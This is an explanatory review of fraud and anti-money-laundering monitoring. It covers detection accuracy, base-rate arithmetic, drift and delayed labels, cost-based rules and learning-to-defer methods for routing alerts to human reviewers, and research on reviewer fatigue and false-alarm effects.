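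Tariq, of the Dutch bank ING, and Hassani, of Eindhoven University of Technology, tested the features on synthetic (program-generated) bank data from IBM. They measured results by F1, which is high only when both precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of bad items that the monitor catches) are high. On a dataset with about 0.1% laundering, plain transaction features gave an F1 of 48%, and the full set of graph and anomaly features gave 79%. On a dataset with half as much laundering, the full set raised F1 from zero to 43%.

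The evidence from real data is weaker. On transfers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the method scored 67.0% and the best rival 66.6%, a smaller gap than the 1.6 points by which the rival's results varied between runs. The labels in that data also mark phishing, not laundering. In practice, a bank sees only part of the graph. According to Nahimana and Gaba, linking accounts across mobile-money providers and banks in enough detail is not yet technically or legally feasible in Rwanda.

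### Why banks keep fixed rules

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki used real data on 183 UBS credit-derivative trades over 129 trading days in the first half of 2025. The data contained no confirmed errors, so they injected artificial ones into the last 40 days. They made values change sign, grow a hundredfold, drift for ten days or more, or freeze for three days.

None of Peysakhovich and Sieradzki's six statistical methods caught any of the frozen values, because a number that repeats the previous day's lies well within the normal range. A fixed rule that flags any value identical to the previous day's caught all of them, with no false alarms. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki call this a structural failure of statistical methods, which is a little too strong. A feature that counted the days since the last change would probably have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to think of frozen values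 before adding it, just as they would before writing the rule.

The full system, which combined a selection of the statistical methods with the rule, did better than any single method on all four kinds of risk figure:

| Risk figure | Injected errors caught | Alerts that were right | F1 | Best single method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a single credit curve | 82% | 69% | 75% | 60% |
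| Sensitivity to an index curve | 84% | 69% | 75% | 66% |
| Present value | 72% | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Profit and loss | 62% | 61% | 61% | 51% |

These results are probably optimistic because Peysakhovich and Sieradzki chose the methods and weights using the same labelled test period on which they report the results, and because many of the injected errors were large. Even so, the system caught only 58% of slow drift errors in the first kind of figure and none in profit and loss, where real values move so much that a gradual error blends in.

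Rules have the opposite weakness of flagging too much. Gronewald and colleagues generated a year of entries for an imaginary garden-tool company and applied four standard audit tests, such as a check for postings at unusual hours. The tests flagged all 573 planted anomalies along with 10,019 normal entries. When the researchers gave the test results to an isolation forest as extra features, it found all 573 and cut the false alarms to 1,881. Some of the gain may come from the timing of entries, which the extra features included and the original 92 numbers lacked. The rules' perfect score is weak evidence of how well they detect anomalies, since the researchers planted every anomaly among entries that the rules would flag.

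*Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for fraud prevention. Rules handle explicit cases, a learned model ranks the others, and analysts take the ambiguous ones. Rules are also easy for a bank to explain to a supervisor.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a bank processes one million payments a day and 100 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.01%. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones, which is its false-alarm rate. Each day it flags 90 bad payments and about 5,000 good ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 1.8%.

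In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If the monitor caught all 100 bad payments instead of 90, precision would rise only to 2.0%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Total alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,090 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
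| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 90% |

For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, the monitor can flag only one good payment in 100,000. The table also overstates the monitor's performance by holding recall at 90%. An operator usually lowers the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, which lets more bad payments through.

Precision also depends on the share of items that are bad, even if the monitor stays the same. If an attack raised the number of bad payments to 10,000 a day, the monitor with the 0.5% false-alarm rate would reach a precision of about 65%. Precision in a test can therefore be misleadingly high if the test contains a larger share of bad items than real data does. In the first UBS dataset, injected errors made up about 4% of the test values and precision was 69%. If only one value in 1,000 were wrong, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a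 precision of about 5%.

### Mobile-money laundering in Rwanda

Nahimana and Gaba designed their monitor around the limited number of investigators a Rwandan provider could employ. They used a synthetic dataset, SAML-D, rather than Rwandan data. Its 9.5 million transactions include 17 types of laundering, but it has no information on mobile-money agents or SIM cards. They trained on the earlier transactions and tested on the last 1.43 million, of which about 1,700 were laundering.

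The baseline was a set of simple rules that flag large amounts and cross-border transfers. The rules caught 525 laundering transactions, or 31%, and raised 151,939 false alarms. LightGBM, with a threshold aimed at 90% precision, raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. It missed 1,633 laundering transactions, for a recall of 3.8%. Combining all six models reduced the alerts to 65 and the correct ones to 59.

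Nahimana and Gaba then estimated the work that these alert rates would create. The daily volumes in this table are hypothetical, as are the assumptions that an alert takes 20 minutes and that an analyst has six productive hours a day:

| Transactions a day | Alerts from rules | Analyst-hours for rules | Alerts from LightGBM | Analyst-hours for LightGBM | Analysts for LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
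| 1 million | 106,600 | 35,533 | 51 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 5 million | 533,000 | 177,666 | 255 | 85 | 14.2 |
| 10 million | 1,066,000 | 355,333 | 510 | 170 | 28.3 |

The workload falls by a factor of about 2,000, but mostly because the model's strict threshold misses so much laundering. It is fairer to compare the model and the rules when they catch similar amounts. The 5% of transactions that LightGBM scored highest contained 34% of the laundering, slightly more than the rules caught by flagging almost 11%. At that level, the model roughly halves the work but still produces 50,000 alerts a day at the lowest volume. Even reviewing only the top 1%, which contained 14% of the laundering, would take more than 550 analysts.

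The model's misses cluster between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units, where laundering looks like ordinary trade. It also missed 51 laundering transactions above 50,000 and caught only 64 of any size, so its recall for large amounts cannot exceed 56%. These counts do not support Nahimana and Gaba's claim that the model reliably catches amounts above 50,000. They report one training run, without margins of error, and present the results as a test of the method that a provider would have to repeat on real data.

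### Why monitors decay and mislead

A monitor trained on last year's payments works well only while new payments resemble them. Engineers call the loss of this resemblance "drift", and it can be gradual or sudden. Harvests, holidays and new products change how people in Rwanda use mobile money. In the UBS data, the values of trades jumped in April 2025 when the United States announced tariffs, though nothing was wrong with the calculations.

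Fraudsters also deliberately change their behaviour once they know how a detection method works. A common trick is card testing, in which criminals make thousands of small charges to see which stolen cards still work. The payments company Stripe says its older models caught 59% of these attacks on its largest users and a newer one catches 97%, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*.

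Retraining needs recent examples with known outcomes, and these arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that assumes card customers will report fraud within several days, but *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for fraud at 30 to 180 days. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) puts it at weeks to months and adds that investigators can cover only some cases. If confirmation takes 90 days, examples of a scheme that starts on 1 March will not reach the training data until the end of May.

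Before outcomes are known, operators can look for signs of drift that don't depend on them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a study from American Express, adapts statistical process control, a manufacturing technique that signals when a measurement leaves its normal range. But a check without outcomes can detect only a change in the payments themselves. If fraudsters start to imitate rent payments, the mix of payments may look the same even though a payment that looks like rent is now more likely to be fraud. Software that estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence also tends to overestimate that accuracy, because drift makes the confidence figures wrong too.

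Some frauds are never discovered, so the bank's records list them as legitimate payments. Suppose the monitor catches 60 of 100 frauds, customers report another 20, and nobody notices the remaining 20. The bank will calculate the monitor's recall as 60 out of 80, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. The next model will then train on 20 frauds labelled as legitimate payments.

Stripe warns merchants in its documentation that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. An honest customer whose card fails may pay another way rather than complain. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, the monitor appears to have perfect precision, and a later monitor trained on those records learns to repeat its mistakes.

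One remedy is to let through a random few of the payments the company would have blocked. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's system, Manapat argued that this gives a correct evaluation of the current model and unbiased training data for the next. If the company lets through one in 20 of these payments, each one counts as 20 in the calculation. The company must accept the fraud losses on the payments it releases.

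Random checks on approved payments can find missed fraud in the same way, but their results also become outdated. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that past outcomes alone cannot guarantee anything about a monitor's current error rate. The proof compares two cases with identical records up to today, where every payment the system is now approving is legitimate in one case and fraudulent in the other. No calculation from the records can distinguish the two cases, so to get a guarantee, a bank has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

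Deng also tested the effect of delayed audit results, using real cryptocurrency transactions and simulated audits. The procedure let the system act alone only where recent audits showed a low enough error rate. It could automate 75% of transactions when audit results were immediate, but only 42% when they arrived seven periods late.

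## How a system decides which cases to send to a person

After a monitor scores a payment, the operator can release it, block it, or have a reviewer look at it first. The cheapest choice depends on how likely the payment is to be bad and on what each kind of mistake costs.

### Three expected costs

If a payment has probability p of being bad, the expected costs are:

- release: pL
- block: (1 − p)D
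- review: c + pmL + (1 − p)fD

L is the loss from a bad payment that goes through, and D is the cost of blocking a good one, mostly in annoyed customers and lost business. Each review costs c. Reviewers mistakenly let through a share m of bad payments and block a share f of good ones.

Take a bank with L = $10,000, D = $50 and c = $10, whose reviewers miss 20% of bad payments and block 5% of good ones (m = 0.2, f = 0.05):

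| Chance that the payment is bad | Release | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.00 | $49.95 | $14.50 | Release |
| 1% | $100.00 | $49.50 | $32.48 | Review |
| 5% | $500.00 | $47.50 | $112.38 | Block |

Review is the cheapest option within a band of probabilities. Its ends are the points where review costs the same as releasing and the same as blocking:

lower end = (c + fD) ÷ ((1 − m)L + fD)

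upper end = ((1 − f)D − c) ÷ ((1 − f)D + mL)

For this bank, the band runs from about 0.16% to 1.83%. The bank should release anything below the band and block anything above it, both without human review.

The upper end is surprisingly low. The system automatically blocks payments that have a 98% chance of being good, because a wrongful block costs only $50, while reviewers let through one bad payment in five, and each of those could lose the bank $10,000. If a wrongful block cost $500, perhaps because the customer was about to lose a house, the band would run from 0.44% to 18.8%.

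The reviewers' skill has an even larger effect. Perfect reviewers, with m and f both zero, would be worth using for any payment with a 0.1% to 80% chance of being bad. If reviewers miss half of the bad payments, that range shrinks to between 0.25% and 0.74%. A bank that has never measured its reviewers' miss rate therefore doesn't know which payments to send them.

L also differs from payment to payment. In the earlier example of a shop that suddenly paid six strangers $150 each, the classifier put the chance of fraud at 7.6%. For one of those payments alone, release costs $11.40 and review costs $14.59, so the bank should release it. If the six payments are either all good or all bad, and a reviewer can judge them in one sitting, L is $900. Release then costs $68.40 and review costs only $25.99. Grouping related alerts into one case can make a review worthwhile when no single alert would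 justify it.

These calculations need p to be a real probability, but many monitors produce scores that are not. One cause is that developers give fraud extra weight in training. If they count every fraud ten times, the model's odds of fraud come out roughly ten times too high, so a score of 10% means a probability of about 1.1%. A bank that took the 10% literally would block a payment it should review.

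### The price of a full queue

Review capacity is limited, so accepting one more case delays the cases behind it. A longer queue therefore raises c, the cost of a review. If every waiting case adds $1 to the cost of a new review, then with 20 cases waiting c is $30, and the band narrows to between 0.41% and 0.85%. With 28 waiting, the band disappears. The bank should then decide every new payment by machine, releasing those below about 0.5% and blocking the rest, until the queue shortens.

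*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops such a rule for social media, where posts far outnumber reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically send a post to a person when its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Because the thresholds don't adjust to the workload, the queue overflows when many borderline posts arrive at once, and when few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have prevented.

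The algorithm makes two estimates for each post. The first is the expected loss if the software decides alone, added up over the time people will be viewing the post. The second is the harm from lengthening the review queue, based on the number of similar posts already waiting. The algorithm sends the post to a reviewer only if the weighted expected loss is larger than the harm from a longer queue, so whether a post gets reviewed might depend on how busy the reviewers are.

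Lykouris and Weng proved that their algorithm's excess loss, compared with an ideal policy under the same limits on reviewers, grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. For a system that uses only software or only people, the excess can grow in direct proportion to that time. However, the model assumes that reviewers always find the right answer. A payments team would have to subtract the losses caused by its reviewers' mistakes from the benefit of a review before deciding to send them a case.

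### Rejection by low confidence

The simplest way to choose cases depends only on the machine's confidence in its answer and takes no account of the reviewer. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting cases, meaning that the machine gives no answer. If the penalty is 1 for each error and c for each rejection, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it answers the cases on which it is at least 90% confident and sends the rest to a person. A lower c leads to more rejections and fewer errors among the remaining answers.

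Chow's rule is the special case of the cost formula in which L and D are 1 and both reviewer error rates are zero, which gives a band from c to 1 − c. The rule is easy to apply because it needs no data on reviewers, but it treats every rejected case as equally costly, whoever receives it. In the payments example, assuming perfect reviewers raises the upper end of the band from 1.83% to 80%, so the bank would send its reviewers many payments that it should block.

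The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if the model tends to overestimate the probability that payments are good, an operator could require more confidence before releasing a payment than before blocking one.

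### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to send each case to the machine or a person, whichever is more likely to decide it correctly. The idea comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising a type of skin cancer without pigment. If the model defers whenever its confidence is low, it will send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this cancer, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

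Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is a special form of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They also tested learning to defer with three kinds of simulated decision-maker: one who was accurate but ignored fairness, one who was strongly biased, and one who was unreliable on some groups of people. The method made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

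Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the optimal rule when all errors cost the same:

defer if P(the reviewer is right on this case) ≥ P(the machine's most likely answer is right)

Suppose a benefits agency's model estimates a 70% chance that a claim is valid. If officials decide 85% of such claims correctly, the claim should go to an official. If the claim depends on foreign tax records, which officials read correctly only 60% of the time, the model should decide it despite the uncertainty. The official may also have information that the model lacks, for instance from a phone call with the claimant.

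To learn the rule, the system needs past cases with both the true answer and the reviewer's decision. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "valid" and "invalid", and train the model to minimise

loss = −log q(true answer) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

where the q's are the model's scores and add up to 1. The second term raises the score for "defer" only on cases like those the reviewer got right. With enough data, the scores for the claim above would settle at 0.7 ÷ 1.85 = 0.38 for "valid" and 0.85 ÷ 1.85 = 0.46 for "defer", so the claim goes to the official.

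As in training classifiers, counting all errors equally does not work for rare fraud. A machine that releases a payment with a 1% chance of being bad is right 99% of the time, while the bank's reviewers, who block 5% of good payments, are right only about 95% of the time. The rule would therefore leave the payment with the machine, at an expected cost of $100, although a review would cost $32. A payments system has to compare expected costs instead, which Mozannar and Sontag's more general formulation allows.

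They also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert decides every case in the larger group correctly. A simple model trained to fit both groups fits neither. If training doesn't count the model's mistakes on cases that will go to the expert, the same model can specialise in the smaller group and get it right. A system that trains the model separately and then compares its confidence with the expert's misses this gain.

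A jointly trained model is weakest on the cases it leaves to people. If half the reviewers are ill, it must decide cases that it never properly learned. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider joint training unsuitable for real operations for this reason. A payments team whose staffing changes from shift to shift probably has more to lose from a sudden shortage of reviewers than to gain from specialisation.

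### Assigning alerts to a team

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also point out that earlier methods rarely limit how many cases each person receives. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the optimal rule sends her every case. Their system, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
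2. A model of reviewer error estimates the probability that each analyst would decide each case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what most banks have.
3. An assigner takes a batch of alerts and looks for the allocation with the highest total probability of correct decisions, given how many cases each person can handle in that period.

Assigning alerts in a batch can lead to more correct decisions than sending each alert to the best available person as it arrives. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right on alert 1 and a 90% chance on alert 2, Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one alert. If alert 1 arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets alert 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving alert 1 to Ben and alert 2 to Ana raises it to 1.80.

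The tests used a public dataset of one million bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Of the generated applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and DeCCaF distributed them among nine synthetic analysts and the classifier. Alves and colleagues wrote formulas that made each analyst's chance of error depend on the details of the application and on the alert score.

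The six scenarios combine two alert volumes with three assumptions about costs. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1. The "rival method" is an earlier form of learning to defer for several experts.

| False-alarm rate of the alert model | Cost of a missed fraud ÷ cost of a wrongful rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Rival method | DeCCaF |
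|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, which appears to be relative to the rival method, since the saving over random assignment averages about 13%. In the top row's scenario, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs, too few to show a difference. When missed fraud was this expensive, the model of reviewer error ranked cases worse than chance.

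Real analysts could be harder to predict. The synthetic analysts' mistakes followed a formula based on data available to DeCCaF, while a real analyst may err because of a confusing screen or a phone call. Each synthetic analyst also had a record of about 2,900 decisions, more than a new employee could supply. Because the tests fixed the number of alerts that each analyst and the classifier received, they measured how well DeCCaF distributed the work but did not test how much of it people should do.

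### Conformal prediction as a triage rule

An operator without good data on reviewers can use conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, apply it to transactions as follows:

1. Set aside past transactions with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
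2. Choose a target coverage, such as 90%.
3. Find the score that 90% of the illicit transactions reach or exceed. Any new transaction with at least that score gets the label "illicit".
4. Find the score that 90% of the normal transactions do not exceed. Any new transaction at or below that score gets the label "normal".
5. Send transactions with both labels to a person.

Suppose that 90% of illicit transactions score at least 0.30 and 90% of normal ones score at most 0.20. With these scores as the cut-offs, no transaction gets both labels, and one scoring 0.25 gets neither. If the operator asks for 99% coverage, the cut-offs might move to 0.05 for "illicit" and 0.60 for "normal". Transactions scoring between 0.05 and 0.60 would then get both labels and go to a reviewer. The operator can set the risk of error for each class directly, as long as new transactions resemble those set aside.

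Shahbazi and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic bank data from IBM, with about 1.24 million test transactions. For their best model, no transactions were ambiguous at 90% target coverage, 4.74% were at 95%, and 11.96% were at 99%. Their weakest model left 30.22% ambiguous at 99%, so a better model leaves reviewers far fewer cases. But even the best model's 4.74% is almost 59,000 transactions. Reviewing them would take nearly 20,000 hours at 20 minutes each, the time Nahimana and Gaba assumed for an alert.

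The cases that the rule treats as settled are a larger problem. At 90% coverage, 14.56% of transactions, or about 180,000, received the label "illicit" alone. Shahbazi and colleagues call these predictions confident, but the test data contained only 2,094 illicit transactions, so at most 1.2% of the labels can be right. If a bank froze every transaction with this label, almost all of them would be legitimate. The guarantee covers recall but not precision, which is low here because laundering is so rare.

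The reported figures are also not fully consistent. At the 99% target, coverage for all transactions is higher than coverage for either class, which is impossible for an average of the two, so the rates are best treated as approximate. Conformal sets can still help to identify ambiguous cases, but the bank also needs the cost calculation to choose the coverage and to decide what to do with a transaction labelled "illicit".

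### Reviewers who change over a shift

The methods so far assume that a reviewer's error rate stays the same all day. If tiredness raises the miss rate at the example bank from 20% to 50% during a shift, a payment with a 1% chance of being bad should go to a reviewer early in the shift but be blocked by machine late in it. By then, the expected cost is $62 for a review and $49.50 for a block.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that takes such changes into account. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy w depends on n, the number of cases she has already decided. During a short warm-up, accuracy rises to a peak:

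w = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n ÷ n_peak)²

After that it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

w = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one set of parameters and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, then falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

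Each case sent to the reviewer makes her slightly worse at later ones, so the system has to plan ahead. FALCON learns to do this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It receives a reward for every correct decision and a penalty if the share of cases going to the reviewer falls outside a set range. It may leave a moderately hard case to the machine early on to keep her fresh for a harder one later.

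Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over all ways of dividing the work between person and machine, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best competing system's. When each system had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead on the everyday objects was 0.8 points with reviewers who hardly tired and 5.0 points with those who tired quickly.

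The reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same kind of curve that FALCON had trained on. One other test used a decline measured in radiologists, but the answers were still simulated. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session. A payments analyst may clear ten easy alerts in the time that one laundering case takes, and can recover during a lunch break. The results are reasonable evidence for considering fatigue when assigning work, but they do not show how much a bank would gain.

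Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the reviewer's probability of being right vary over time without assuming a particular curve. Their system defers to the reviewer whenever that probability is at least as high as the machine's at that moment. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. Another uses a recurrent neural network, a model with a memory of earlier steps, and also receives the reviewer's results on the cases sent to her.

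On small photographs of ten kinds of object, both versions beat ordinary learning to defer by about 0.9 to 3.5 points, depending on which of three people the simulated reviewer imitated. Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the three people's real ones, in their original order. The recurrent version gained a similar 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be chance. This test is better evidence than simulation alone, but sorting photographs is very different from investigating a payment.

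Without feedback on the reviewer's recent results, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points, because the usual pattern over time already predicted most of the change in the reviewer's performance. This is encouraging for finance, where a bank may not discover an analyst's mistakes for months but knows immediately how many hours she has worked. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but a bank would often receive it too late to help.

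### When confidence is a bad guide

All of these methods can fail when a case differs from the model's training data but the model still scores it with confidence. A model trained on fraud involving stolen passwords may have learned that a familiar phone, a familiar location and an ordinary amount indicate an honest payment. If a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money herself, all three signs are present, and the model might put the chance of fraud at 0.01%. That is far below the bottom of the review band, so no person sees the payment, and better reviewers would not help.

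*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out when acting only on high-confidence cases makes decisions more accurate. For every threshold, decisions above it must be right at least as often as those in any band just below it. Suppose decisions made with 90% to 95% confidence are right 94% of the time, but those above 95% are right only 91% of the time because they include cases of a new scam. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would then make the automatic decisions less accurate.

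Doku distinguishes two reasons for a model's uncertainty. The model may have too little data, for instance about a new customer, or drift may have made its data out of date. The number of past observations is a good measure of confidence for a new customer, but it can mislead after drift, because a long history may describe behaviour that has stopped. In film-rating data split by date, raising a threshold based on these counts made accuracy fall three times, as often as withholding decisions at random did. When the threshold was based on how much several models disagreed, or on how recent the data were, accuracy fell once or twice.

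Training a second model to recognise the cases that the main model gets wrong is not a dependable solution. In the film-rating data, such a model ranked an exceptional case above an ordinary one about 71% of the time in training but only about 62% on new data. Guessing would give 50%. Doku recommends testing the confidence rule on data the model has not seen. For a bank, those data should be as recent as the delay in confirming fraud allows.

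### Random checks on unflagged cases

A bank can find confident mistakes by sending reviewers a random sample of the payments that the monitor passed. The selection must not depend on the model's score, or the audit will miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model. The audit can take place after settlement, since its main purpose is to learn what the monitor misses.

Auditing unflagged payments turns up few bad ones because bad payments are rare. With a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the monitor in the earlier example left about 995,000 payments a day unflagged, of which 10 were bad. If reviewers audited 1,000 of these a day and missed 20% of the bad ones they saw, they would find one about every four months. At $10 a review, the audit would cost $10,000 a day, as much as one bad payment costs.

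The audit is much better at detecting a large new scheme. If a scam started getting 1,000 bad payments a day past the monitor, the same reviewers would have a 55% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 91% chance within three days. Such a scam would cost the bank $10 million a day, far more than the audit.

If reviewers check about 2,400 random unflagged payments and find no bad ones, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.16% of unflagged payments are bad, allowing for the 20% of bad payments that reviewers miss. In this example, the review band starts at 0.16%, so the bank has some evidence that it is right not to review these payments as a group. The group may still contain a small cluster of payments that the bank should review.

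Operators can make the audit more efficient by selecting payments more often when they are large, go to a new payee or follow an unusual pattern. They then have to weight each audited payment by the inverse of its chance of selection, as with the blocked payments that Stripe released at random. Every payment still needs some chance of selection, because even the most ordinary-looking one may be a scam.

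Lykouris and Weng object to setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, since it wastes capacity when the queue is long. Their alternative sends a post to a reviewer when the software has data on too few similar posts to determine whether it is better to keep or remove them. Such posts go to the front of the queue, but only one may wait there at a time. This works well for learning about new types of case but less well for detecting changes in familiar ones, because the algorithm assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type stays the same. The fraudsters in the earlier example, who imitate rent payments, exploit that assumption, so a bank has reason to keep at least a small random sample for review.

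Random cases also help measure reviewers' performance. Alves and colleagues warn that a system like DeCCaF may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, which would make her results look worse than her colleagues'. They suggest periodically giving every analyst a random selection of cases so that the comparison is fair. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer cannot detect when she has recovered, and they suggest sending her one occasionally. In both situations, the bank can judge a reviewer's decisions only once it knows the true outcomes.

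## How alert volume affects reviewers

The cost formulas for routing cases treat m, the share of bad payments that a reviewer lets through, as fixed for each reviewer. Experiments suggest that m also depends on how long the reviewer has been working through the queue, how rare bad cases are in it, and how often earlier alerts were false. A monitor that sends more alerts can therefore lengthen the queue and also make each review less reliable.

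Most of these experiments come from psychology laboratories and from computer security, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions, so their results don't apply directly to people who review money-laundering alerts.

### Long watches and rare targets

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews later research and describes two possible causes. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background (lower sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before they report one (a higher criterion). A tired investigator might overlook a suspicious transfer, or might see it and no longer think it worth escalating.

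In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants monitored moving objects on a screen in 110-second blocks. When each block contained 16 targets, they missed 29% in the first block and about 17% later. When each block contained only two, they missed 40% in the first block and as much as 76% in the last. Two targets are too few to measure the miss rate in any single block precisely, but performance worsened over time only when targets were rare.

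Regular feedback slows the decline in vigilance. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute task in which sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 between the first and last blocks for participants without feedback, and by 0.40 for those who were periodically told how they were doing. Money-laundering investigators get little feedback of this kind, because banks seldom learn what became of the reports they file.

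People also miss rare targets more often even when they don't have to keep watch for long. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of cases with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

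In the earlier example of a bank that gets 5,090 alerts a day, only 90, or 1.8%, concern bad payments. Its reviewers would miss about six bad payments a day if they missed 7% of those, and 27 if they missed 30%.

The rarity effect probably applies to money-laundering alerts better than the vigilance decrement does. An investigator opens a file and reads it, perhaps for 20 minutes, which is more active than watching a screen for a brief signal. But after reading files with nothing suspicious in them, she still comes to expect nothing suspicious in the next one.

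### Alarms that are usually false

People may also stop responding to a system that often raises false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. A bank's reviewers usually have to record a decision on every alert, so they would be more likely to close alerts hastily than to ignore them.

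In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) describe an experiment closer to a reviewer's job. They asked 51 people to classify 50 security alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. For 25 of the participants, half of the alerts were false, and for the other 26, 86% were false.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) found that the group with more false alarms was 40% slower and had 47% lower precision than the group with fewer. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught.

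The mix of alerts alone would produce this difference in precision. Both groups classified about three-quarters of the alerts correctly on average. A reviewer who correctly classifies three-quarters of the true alarms and three-quarters of the false ones has a precision of 75% when the two are equally common, but 33% when 43 of the 50 alerts are false.

In this experiment, the false alarms took up time but did not clearly cause misses. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) even suggest, partly from personal experience, that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms because these show them what normal activity looks like. The experiment was also a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. Each participant in the 86% group saw only seven true alarms, the median session lasted under 16 minutes, and participants,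 unlike the team at Citigroup, could not ignore alerts.

### Relying on the machine

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it is usually right. In an experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 40 people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions that the system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of these than people whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. Participants monitored well when they had no other task.

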